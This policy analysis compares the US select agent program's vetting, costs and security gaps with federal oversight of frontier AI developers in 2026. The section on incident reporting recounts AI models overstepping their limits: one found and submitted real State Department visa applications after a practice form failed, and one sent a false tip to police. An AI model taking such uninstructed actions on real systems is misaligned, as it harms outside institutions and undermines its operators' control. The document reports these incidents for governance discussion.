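Tier 1 employers had to set up their suitability assessments with help from lawyers, health services, human resources staff and the local police. Some added a yearly psychiatric review. Background checks and assessments could cost more than $2,000 per person, usually paid from the institution's general budget rather than research grants. Responsible Officials said that some scientists found the process intrusive, but the officials had not seen anyone leave because of it.

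Universities could save money by rearranging rooms so that fewer people had access to Tier 1 agents. Public health and veterinary laboratories often could not, because their staff share open spaces and test for many diseases in the same rooms. They would have had to assess almost everyone, and several gave up Tier 1 agents or their whole registration.

The main problem with the FBI's check was the wait, which interviewees put at one to a few months for US citizens and much longer for many foreigners. A new employee can do little select agent work in that time, but still draws a salary. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners for this reason. One university veterinary laboratory decided against registering partly because it often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians. Delays also cause problems for scientists with research grants, which limit how much money they can carry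 over to the next year.

Many institutions reduced or ended visits by outside scientists. Most hosts put visitors through their own programmes, even visitors already enrolled in one at home, because the hosts worried about safety, security and liability. So some of this burden comes from the hosts' caution rather than the federal check.

#### Inactivation and paperwork

The 2017 rule on killing pathogens was probably the most expensive for some laboratories. Laboratories had to keep records showing that their methods worked, and although the rule did not explicitly require new experiments, many had to repeat tests to produce those records. This cost about $100,000 for two relatively low-risk agents, and several million dollars for a laboratory with several agents and methods. Because the work was experimental, the money came from research budgets.

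Confirming that a virus was dead was technically difficult. Scientists do this by adding the treated sample to living cells and looking for infection. The chemicals that kill the virus also poison the cells, so scientists must dilute the sample first, which makes a small amount of surviving virus harder to detect. The programme's guidance called for a risk "as low as realistically possible" but gave no figure. Local safety committees were unsure what inspectors would accept, and some set extremely strict standards or hesitated to approve any method. Nearly a year after the rule appeared, several virus laboratories were still waiting for approval and had to keep their treated samples inside high containment.

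After Dugway the tests had an obvious purpose, but a clear numerical standard might have achieved the same safety with less delay.

One researcher estimated that administration took up 20–25% of his time. Inspectors sometimes interpreted a rule differently from one year to the next, so labs had to rewrite plans that had already passed. Graduate students who worked with select agents took one or two years longer than average to finish their degrees. When the government added the SARS virus to the list in 2012, many researchers closed their SARS programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. A related coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic about seven years later, though it is unclear whether the lost work would have helped.

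Berger and colleagues also reported that several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years, but had continued to hire people to study tuberculosis and other unlisted organisms in high-containment laboratories. This bears on Morse's objection about containment, because if containment were the main obstacle, hiring for tuberculosis research should have suffered too. The select agent rules are a more likely cause, although funding priorities could also explain the difference.

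### Maximum-containment laboratories

At biosafety level 4, where people work with Ebola and similar viruses, safety and security are especially hard to separate. Staff wear sealed, air-supplied suits that restrict their movement. Before working alone, a newcomer learns to check the suit for leaks, enters and leaves the laboratory many times with a mentor, and logs many hours of supervised practice. Some institutions also require experience at level 3. Few such laboratories exist, so drug trials and basic research compete for the same space.

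All of this would be necessary even if Ebola virus were not a select agent. The rules add inventories, controlled entry and the FBI's check, and the Army adds its own screening. Medical and behavioural health tests alone generally take one or two months.

Lisa Hensley, who ran a virology division at USAMRIID, told Grant that when she arrived in 1998, she was cleared to enter the level 4 laboratory in about a month. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a level 3 laboratory and start training. She blamed background checks and psychological and medical testing. Much of this went beyond what the select agent rules required of universities at the time.

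Hensley also described problems getting samples from abroad. A US soldier died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan in 2009, and a German institute studied the virus. Her laboratory spent nine months trying to get a sample. She said that other countries had adopted their own strict laws and become hesitant to share, and that the Army had extra rules. She accepted the regulations as a condition of doing the work, even though they slowed it down.

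### France's stricter rules

*Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (Goossens, 2024) describes anthrax research at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. France's rules on dangerous microbes and toxins are stricter than the American ones and carry judicial penalties. The institute produced anthrax vaccines from the 19th century until the early 1970s. It returned to anthrax in 1986 and studied the bacterium's toxins, genetics and possible treatments until about 2015. Goossens, who worked there, calls the layers of regulation added since the start of this century a striking example of how society shapes a field of research. He hopes the institute will one day resume its anthrax work.

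He calls the essay a personal and sometimes subjective view, and the dates alone do not prove that regulation ended the research. A laboratory can also close because its leader retires or its funding runs out. But if strict rules helped end anthrax research at an institution with such a long history in the subject, they could have done much more harm to research than adding paperwork.

The institute's museum also holds sealed vials of Pasteur's original anthrax vaccines. Genetic sequencing might show how he weakened the bacteria, which nobody knew at the time. Regulators have good reason to care about old vials, because in 1954 a colleague tested 100 old anthrax samples from the museum and revived four, three of them as virulent as when they were new. Goossens asks institutions to be careful before destroying such material, since they cannot reverse the decision.

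### Which half of the programme causes which cost

The costs of vetting people come from the FBI's check and the employer's assessment, while the costs of the rules for sites and inventories come from registration and inspection by CDC and USDA. Some costs would exist without either set of rules, and the Carnegie Mellon figures cannot be used to separate vetting costs from site and inventory costs.

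Under this division, most of the documented spending comes from the rules for sites and inventories. The main burden of vetting is time rather than money, and its largest documented expense is the employer's assessment, which the FBI does not carry out. At $2,000 per person, assessing 50 people would cost $100,000, about as much as validating inactivation methods for two low-risk agents. The wait for the FBI can still seriously harm a laboratory that depends on foreign staff or short grants.

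| Documented cost | Source | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| New staff who cannot start work, and laboratories that stop hiring foreigners | Berger and colleagues | Vetting people: the FBI's check |
| Suitability assessments at over $2,000 per person | Berger and colleagues | Vetting people: the employer |
| Six to nine months before a newcomer can enter an Army laboratory | Grant | Vetting people: largely the Army's own screening |
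| Fewer visiting scientists | Berger and colleagues | Vetting people: partly the hosts' own caution |
| Barriers, alarms and their maintenance | Berger and colleagues | Sites and inventories |
| Research money spent on security upgrades, reported by about 40% in one survey | Morse | Sites and inventories |
| Tests of inactivation methods, from $100,000 to several million dollars | Berger and colleagues | Sites and inventories |
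| Records of exact sample volumes | Grant | Sites and inventories |
| Administration, up to a quarter of one researcher's time | Berger and colleagues | Mostly sites and inventories, with some staff records |
| Destroyed culture collections | Morse | Sites and inventories, though poor funding may explain some losses |
| Fear of prosecution after the Butler case | Popular Science | Neither: criminal law, though reports of lost vials can start an investigation |
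| Slow work in sealed suits and competition for space | Shurtleff and colleagues | Neither: safety and a shortage of laboratories |
| Foreign samples that arrive late or never | Grant | Neither: mainly foreign laws and Army rules |
| Higher cost per paper than the control, by 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola | Dias and colleagues | Neither alone: the figures combine both halves with changes in funding and research |

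## What the rules did for security, and what they miss

Congress imposed these rules to keep dangerous pathogens away from people who would misuse them. Nobody can count the attacks the rules may have prevented, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from the forms that laboratories must file when an agent goes missing or escapes.

### Thefts, losses and releases

Henkel and two colleagues at CDC published the first full count of these forms in 2012. As Morse summarises it, laboratories filed 727 reports between 2004 and 2010, of which 639 concerned releases, 88 losses and none theft. Only one of the reported losses turned out to be real. A sample of *Coccidioides immitis*, a soil fungus that can infect the lungs, disappeared in the post, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in those years, so the loss rate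 was about 0.03%. Pillai and colleagues record that the government has since taken the fungus off the list.

The Federal Select Agent Program's figures for 2024 are similar, except that releases are much more common.

| | 2004–2010 (seven years) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported thefts | 0 | 0 |
| Reported losses | 88 | 9 |
| Losses confirmed | 1 | 0 |
| Reported releases | 639 | 273 |
| Transfers completed | 3,412 | 188 |
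| Infections linked to releases | 11 | 0 |

Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping problems, such as staff using up or destroying an agent without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing agent.

The rise in reported releases probably reflects better reporting. According to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), the yearly totals behind Henkel's count grew from 16 reports in the first year to 269 in 2010. Henkel's team attributed the growth to outreach, including guidance issued in 2008. Accidents are unlikely to have become 17 times more common in six years, so the early totals probably missed many incidents.

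Some laboratories may still be reporting too little. *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes a concern that laboratories with no reports for several years may be hiding or overlooking incidents. If so, they could pose more risk than laboratories that report regularly. CDC asked for the study, which covered 21 laboratories registered for at least six years.

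None of the 11 infected workers died or infected anyone else. Henkel's team put the rate at 1.6 infections per 10,000 approved workers, compared with 16 to 22 illnesses per 10,000 workers in scientific research generally. This comparison makes select agent laboratories look safer than it should, because the general figure covers all occupational illnesses, not just infections.

### Why a record without thefts proves little

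The simplest problem is that the record has no baseline. Before 1997, no American laboratory had to tell CDC that it held a dangerous human pathogen, so nobody knows how often people stole them before then.

Thefts may also have been so rare that a clean record would be likely even without the rules. Suppose that without them someone would steal a select agent once every ten years on average. The expected number of thefts over the table's eight years would then be 0.8. If thefts happen independently of each other, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−0.8), or about 45%. The clean record is still evidence that detectable thefts are not common, because if they happened once a year on average, the chance of eight clean years would be about one in 3,000.

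A careful theft would also not appear in these figures, because counting vials does not reveal a small amount taken from one of them. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax letters would not have produced a theft report. A laboratory would not notice the theft of a vial it had never recorded, and the 2024 figures include two cases in which laboratories found select agents outside registered space or not listed in the inventory.

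The transfer figures have a similar gap. The 3,412 transfers presumably don't include Dugway's accidental shipments of live anthrax, because staff there believed the bacteria were dead and could be shipped without approval.

A better argument for the rules is that they directly obstruct two ways criminals have obtained pathogens, buying them from legitimate suppliers and stealing them. Morse cites a survey by Seth Carus of cases since 1900, in which these two methods accounted for more than half of the known cases. The other methods were producing the agent and using naturally contaminated material. Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria with a forged letterhead, but a supplier today could not lawfully ship them until the programme had registered his laboratory and approved the transfer. This does not show how many people the rules have stopped, but it is a good reason to think that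 they made it harder for criminals to buy pathogens.

### Agents that anyone might find in nature

Many select agents are found in soil, animals or insects in the United States. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman argued in 2010 that someone with some training could isolate them without access to a registered laboratory. They accepted that the rules contribute to security for smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, and for agents that were then difficult to obtain from nature, such as Ebola virus. For the others, they thought the rules might give a false sense of security.

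The programme's own data support the premise that some select agents occur naturally in the United States. In 2024, laboratories told CDC that they had found the plague bacterium in nine animal specimens and three human ones. They reported the bacterium that causes tularaemia, another Tier 1 agent, 214 times, including 68 times in animals. USDA received 12 reports of anthrax in animals. Some of the people may have been infected abroad, but that is a less likely explanation for the animal cases.

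Morse replies that the rules still give prosecutors something to charge. A person who cultures plague bacteria from a dead rodent and keeps them without registering is breaking the law, and prosecutors do not have to prove a plan to attack anyone. The ricin cases the FBI described to Congress in 1999 show why this is useful. But prosecutors can act only if somebody discovers the culture, and a possession charge is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder.

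Getting an organism from nature also takes more work than buying it from a culture collection. A collection sells a pure, identified strain, while someone who starts with soil or a sick animal has to find the organism and identify it. Even a group that has a culture may fail to use it successfully, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The rules therefore probably stop some unskilled people and do least to stop a trained microbiologist.

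Casadevall and Relman's point was also one of the main arguments for dividing the list by risk. If laboratory security cannot stop people from obtaining an organism, there is less reason to make every laboratory pay for it.

### Pathogens that are not on the list

Any list of dangerous agents needs a cutoff, and it is hard to say exactly where that should be. CDC's original list of 1997 had 42 agents and toxins. The committee took them from an existing list by the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls. It considered, among other things, whether anyone had previously turned the agent into a weapon, which favours past threats over new ones.

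Pillai and colleagues tested whether a scoring system could determine which pathogens belong on the select agent list. They compiled fact sheets on 73 pathogens, about half of them on the HHS list, and scored each from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, such as the death rate and the availability of treatments. Each criterion had a weight of 1, 2 or 3, so a score of 8 on a criterion with a weight of 3 added 24 points. They then plotted the pathogens on two scales, how feasible an attack would be and how bad its consequences would be. Select agents should appear in the corner where both totals are high.

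As a check, the team invented four organisms that should never qualify, including one that scored well on everything but did not infect humans. It then tried thousands of weightings and discarded any that put one of these organisms in the select agent corner.

The results mostly agreed with the official list, which suggests that the list is not arbitrary. But wherever the team drew the threshold, some pathogens would score close to it, and a small change in the weights could move them across.

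The weights depended on expert opinion. When 13 experts ranked the criteria, ten put the death rate first, but its average rank was 2.8, so the other three must have placed it around ninth on average. Published data were also scarcest on how long a pathogen survives in the air and how much of it a person must inhale or swallow to fall ill, both of which matter for an attack.

An organism can be dangerous without being on the list. The 2024 list covers hybrids that combine the COVID-19 virus with the 2003 SARS virus, but not the COVID-19 virus itself. This makes sense, because guarding laboratory stocks does little once a virus has spread to millions of people. But if a dangerous new pathogen emerges, laboratories can also work with it outside the programme until the government adds it to the list.

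### Synthetic DNA

A list of organisms works best if people can get them only from other people or from nature. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built the poliovirus genome chemically and recovered infectious virus from it. Morse cites this and a 2010 experiment, in which a synthetic genome controlled a bacterial cell, among several advances that could let someone get around the rules.

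The programme does address some of this. Since 2005, its list has included the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists reconstructed decades after it disappeared. The programme also tracks some genetic material. In 2024, genomic material from eastern equine encephalitis virus was the most frequent subject of identification reports to CDC, with 338 cases. Laboratories also need permission before they make DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal listed toxins.

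All of these controls apply to people who already have a regulated item or have asked to make one. A person can assemble a virus in secret, or isolate one from a rodent, without passing an FBI check. Registering and inspecting laboratories cannot detect secret assembly, so a control would have to apply earlier, for example when a customer orders DNA.

Morse wrote in 2015, and his examples are older. They show that synthesis was possible for skilled scientists, but not that it was an easy way for a criminal to obtain a select agent. Poliovirus is also not a select agent.

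### Laboratories that never register

Most reported accidents happen in hospital and diagnostic laboratories that lawfully handle select agents without registering. Their staff may work with a sample on an open bench before a test shows what it contains. In 2024, unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the 273 release reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people (93%) who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Most known exposures therefore happened in places the programme does not routinely inspect, although staff there were trying to diagnose patients and had no reason to hide anything.

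A laboratory that operates in secret poses a different problem. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside, the company Prestige Biotech was keeping medical test kits, close to 1,000 mice, and refrigerators and freezers full of samples. Officials searched the building in March 2023. Some containers were labeled with the names of pathogens, including HIV and the malaria parasite.

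CDC inspected the site that May and reported no evidence of select agents. But it relied on the labels and did not test the samples, so nobody can be sure what was there. In November 2023, a House committee criticised the decision not to test and reported that one freezer had been labelled "Ebola".

The Reedley case exposed two gaps. The programme inspects laboratories that apply to it but has no routine way of finding those that do not. Its rules also did not require the company to register to keep HIV or the malaria parasite, because neither is on the select agent list. Ebola virus is listed, so the company would have needed to register if that freezer's label was accurate. Canada's broader system requires private laboratories to have a licence for many pathogens that are not on the US list. Such a rule would have made it easier to act against the company, but somebody would still have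 had to find the laboratory.

### Second-hand laboratory equipment

The programme controls agents, but not the equipment used to grow, preserve or analyse them. In September 2026 GAO reported on how federal laboratories dispose of this equipment (GAO-26-107729). HHS and USDA sold 1,316 items between 2022 and 2025 to people and companies in the United States and Canada, some of them apparently resellers, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*.

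Nine of the items were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods subject to export controls. Federal rules required the two departments to tell the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the disposal of government property, that these items were on the list, but they had not done so. HHS's policy did not include the requirement, and GSA's computer system had no field for the information.

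GAO also used invented identities, one of them a non-profit organisation, to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. Neither department had assessed that risk before selling equipment. Both had concentrated on decontamination, which protects the next user from infection but doesn't establish who that user is.

*US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk* (Cathell, 2026) stressed the export-controlled items, which were only 0.7% of the total. The report is evidence that the control is weak, but GAO's own purchases do not show that a terrorist has ever bought such equipment. Private laboratories and dealers can also sell used equipment, so better federal procedures would only partly solve the problem.

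The finding is still awkward for HHS and USDA, because their programme must approve every transfer of anthrax. GAO recommended that both departments regularly assess the risks of resale and work with GSA to reduce them. It also recommended that HHS change its policy so that staff identify controlled items, and that GSA give agencies a standard way to flag them. All three generally agreed.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous research

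In July 2026 the Trump administration took a different approach from the select agent list, issuing a policy that ends federal support for what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen or toxin in ways that could, for instance, make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. The policy also tightens oversight of work with foreign researchers in countries or organisations of concern. It is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

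Under this policy, an experiment's possible consequences matter as well as the name of the organism. Suppose a scientist wants to make a mild, unlisted animal virus spread between people. The select agent rules might not apply until the new virus had been made and the government had listed it. A rule based on consequences can stop the experiment before it starts. The select agent rules already work this way for a few restricted experiments, which require permission, but most of these begin with a listed agent.

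The disadvantage of the new policy is that people have to predict what an experiment will do, whereas an inspector can compare the contents of a freezer with a list of names. The lead scientist on a project must keep judging whether the work has become dangerous, and has an interest in continuing it. A new federal board will review proposals for work in the dangerous category and advise the agency that would fund it, but reasonable experts may disagree about the same proposal.

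ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, objected that the categories were broad and that ending the research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. By its own terms, the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products, so its effect will depend largely on how the board treats research that might lead to one.

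The policy also applies only to federally funded research, so it would not have covered a private business like the one in Reedley. A group of agencies will consider whether to extend controls to privately funded work. The select agent rules apply regardless of who funds the work, so each approach covers some work that the other misses. The new policy is best understood as an admission that the list is not enough on its own, since the list remains in force.

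### Germany's approach

Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and it did not respond with new biosecurity legislation. Morse, drawing on work by Jonathan Tucker, explains that the United States treated bioterrorism as a security problem and tightened control over a short list of possible weapons. Germany saw it mainly as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on its existing public health and biosafety laws.

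The oldest of these, the Reich Epidemic Act of 1900, required scientists to have certain qualifications and a state licence to work with dangerous pathogens. Later laws covered genetic engineering, workplace safety, and diseases of people, animals and plants. Together they regulated more agents than the American list, because they applied to every organism in the two highest of four hazard groups. Switzerland and Canada used similar systems.

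Britain passed an anti-terrorism law in 2001 that set security requirements for laboratories and let the government vet their staff. Its list of 82 agents and toxins was longer than the American one. The lists in France and Australia were much shorter, with 37 and 22 agents respectively, according to figures the National Research Council published in 2009.

Germany's broad rules help with the gaps described above, because a laboratory there cannot avoid regulation by choosing a dangerous pathogen that nobody has thought of as a weapon. But rules written to prevent accidents depend on scientists wanting to avoid them, so they offer less protection against someone who intends harm. No published comparison of thefts or attacks shows which country's system is safer, and these events are so rare that a comparison might not settle the question.

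The two systems would differ most in how they treat an insider. Germany required the equivalent of a security clearance only for work with the highest hazard group, which includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses. The anthrax bacterium is normally in the group below. A German scientist in Ivins's position would have needed the right qualifications and a licence, and would probably have got both easily.

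## Who oversees and vets AI developers in the United States today

No federal agency does for AI developers what CDC, USDA and the FBI do for laboratories that hold select agents. A company does not have to register with the federal government to train a model with a hazardous capability, and its staff do not have to pass a government check to work with the model weights. Federal agencies test models only if the developer agrees. The government can still block access to a model under export law, and did so for 18 days in June 2026.

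As of December 2026, the two systems compare as follows.

| Task | Select agents | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is dangerous | HHS and USDA publish lists | The head of the National Security Agency applies a classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Registering organisations | CDC or USDA, by law | Nobody at federal level |
| Testing or inspecting | CDC and USDA inspect laboratories | Federal agencies test models if developers agree |
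| Checking staff | The FBI, and the employer for Tier 1 agents | The developer, if it chooses |
| Checking users | CDC or USDA approves each recipient | The developer, sometimes with the government |
| Receiving incident reports | CDC and USDA, by law | Three federal agencies, voluntarily |
| Refusing permission | CDC or USDA | The Commerce Department, through export licences |

The Biden administration came closer to a federal register. In 2023 it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require regular reports from developers of powerful models. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law and AI, describes what the companies had to report: the models they were training, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. President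 Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement in January 2025.

### Voluntary testing under the June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*. The director consults other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

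The developer of a covered frontier model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. The developer can also work with the government to choose *trusted partners*, organisations that receive the model early so they can make critical infrastructure more secure. A draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

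All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), found no penalty for staying out, but warned that companies that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. A developer with large federal customers may therefore feel it has to take part. Several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May, before the order existed, to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

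The NSA director designates models much as HHS and USDA list pathogens, but the designation has much weaker effects. Every laboratory that wants to keep an organism HHS has listed must register, while a developer whose model the NSA designates gains the option of offering access.

Developers also have less information than laboratories. Anyone can read the select agent list, whereas the NSA's tests are classified and the agencies share results with developers "as appropriate". The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone grow anthrax but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

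The Commerce Department has a testing body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. CAISSI is supposed to be independent, but *AP sources* (2026), a November Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. GAO was concerned that CDC and USDA inspected laboratories belonging to their own departments, whereas the concern about CAISSI is that political pressure could affect its judgement of a model even if it has no commercial interest in the result.

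### How Commerce blocked two models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company. The two actions did not conflict legally, because the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on voluntary testing and the order does not change the existing powers of federal departments.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 for the general public and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed permission before it gave any foreign person in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented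 use of export controls.

LawAI explains that export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the letter could cover employees there. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). DW reported that the government had identified potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse.

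Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. In late June the government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to withdraw the licence requirement. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered access by foreign staff.

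Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company began restoring access on 1 July. The government had therefore used a licence requirement to obtain commitments that it could only request under the voluntary framework.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

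Suppose that Ingrid Vos, the Dutch microbiologist, had left her university for a job at Anthropic on a work visa. CDC had approved her to handle *Brucella* after the FBI searched her record. Under Lutnick's letter, she would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 whatever her record, because she was foreign. An American colleague with a felony conviction could have kept using the model, even though CDC would have had to deny that colleague access to *Brucella*.

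Export controls let the Commerce Department act quickly, but they do not screen Americans and generally do not apply to software that a developer has published without restrictions. LawAI concluded that the government generally cannot use them to stop the publication of free, open-source software. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights may therefore be harder to control than one that keeps them secret.

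### Who checks staff and users

The June order does not require developers to send their employees' names to the FBI. It mentions insider risk only as one of the conditions on the government's access to a developer's model.

Levi and colleagues advised developers that they might need staff with security clearances to take part in the classified tests. Those employees would go through a government background investigation, which usually covers more than the FBI's select agent check. But clearances are for people who need to see government secrets, so an engineer who could copy a model's weights but had no part in the classified tests would not need one.

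AI developers decide how much screening to do for most of their staff. Universities with Tier 1 agents also design their own suitability assessments, but they must have a written procedure that CDC or USDA can inspect. AI developers have no equivalent federal duty.

In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, partly to improve protection of model weights. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to work on security, monitoring and other safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident had caused the delay. Better protection could make the weights harder to steal, but it does not help an employer identify engineers who might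 try to steal them.

Anthropic also lets outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei wants evaluators at AI companies to have the same access as employees. Such evaluators could find problems that a visitor would miss, but they would also increase the number of insiders. The select agent programme is more cautious, since even its own inspectors need an escort near the agents.

Developers and the government have both limited who can use the strongest models. When Commerce first relaxed its controls on Mythos 5, it gave access to a few cybersecurity firms but not the public. The June order takes a similar approach with its trusted partners. Security firms need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so limited access can preserve much of the benefit while keeping the models away from most criminals.

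The order does not define what makes a partner trustworthy or require partners to vet the employees who will use the model. A trusted partner could therefore give the model to an employee whom nobody has checked. In the pathogen programme, each university employee needs individual approval before getting access, even if the university is registered.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

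On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) described it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. The auditor could do some of the work of a Select Agent Program inspector. However, no agency can punish a company for breaking the accord, whereas CDC can suspend a laboratory's registration after a bad inspection.

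On 4 October Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as head of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body. Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry. The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

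The force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around the end of January 2027. Under its charter, it is also to propose ways to improve the federal response to incidents under existing law. Clayton can coordinate agencies and press companies to act, but the force does not license or inspect anyone.

### Reporting incidents

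The force's first substantial work has been on incident reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The company had told the model to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, and the model found the real one online. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

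The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. A few days later it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

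The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if the agent affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the guidance generally treats the incident differently. It also covers near misses, and asks companies to:

- preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to alter
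- reconstruct what the agent did and find the underlying cause
- strengthen their controls before they restart the system

The task force's demand for immediate disclosure is the closest AI equivalent to Form 3, which laboratories must file by law. On 17 October Clayton told a television interviewer that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", but he was still only considering compulsory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The demand therefore rested on political pressure rather than a federal reporting rule.

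Even a strict reporting rule would have done little in another case that Hoefer describes. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

Hoefer also points out that a company's frank report could help a prosecutor or plaintiff show what its engineers knew and when. Scientists had a similar fear after the Butler case, which began when Butler himself reported missing vials. Developers who expect the same treatment may write reports that are less useful for preventing the next incident.

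### What the FBI does

The FBI's clearest role is in investigating AI-related crimes. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, with representatives from the FBI and the National Security Division. Its duties include organising criminal and civil cases, preventing overlap between investigations and advising on new laws, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum that set up the task force names foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might misuse the technology.

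If the task force asks, federal prosecutors will notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* also reports that the department plans to press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. Neither account includes background checks on the companies' staff among the duties it describes.

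The June order takes the same approach to crime, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, under laws that include the wire fraud statute. Prosecutors also charged Larry Wayne Harris with wire fraud in the plague case. Congress has since barred restricted persons from possessing select agents, but has not passed a similar ban for model weights.

Security agencies are more prominent in AI oversight than in the select agent programme. The NSA judges the models, CISA and the NSA receive incident reports, and the head of national intelligence leads the White House force. But none of these roles includes checking the people who want access, which is the FBI's main task in the select agent programme.

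### Bills, state laws and proposals from the companies

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed compulsory rules. The proposals include independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according to *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. None had become law by late November 2026.

Several states have gone further:

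- A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers disclose their safety frameworks and notify the authorities of critical incidents.
- In New York, developers have had to register since November 2026, and the rest of the state's RAISE Act applies from January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.
- Connecticut has passed narrower rules on internal risk reports and protection for whistleblowers.

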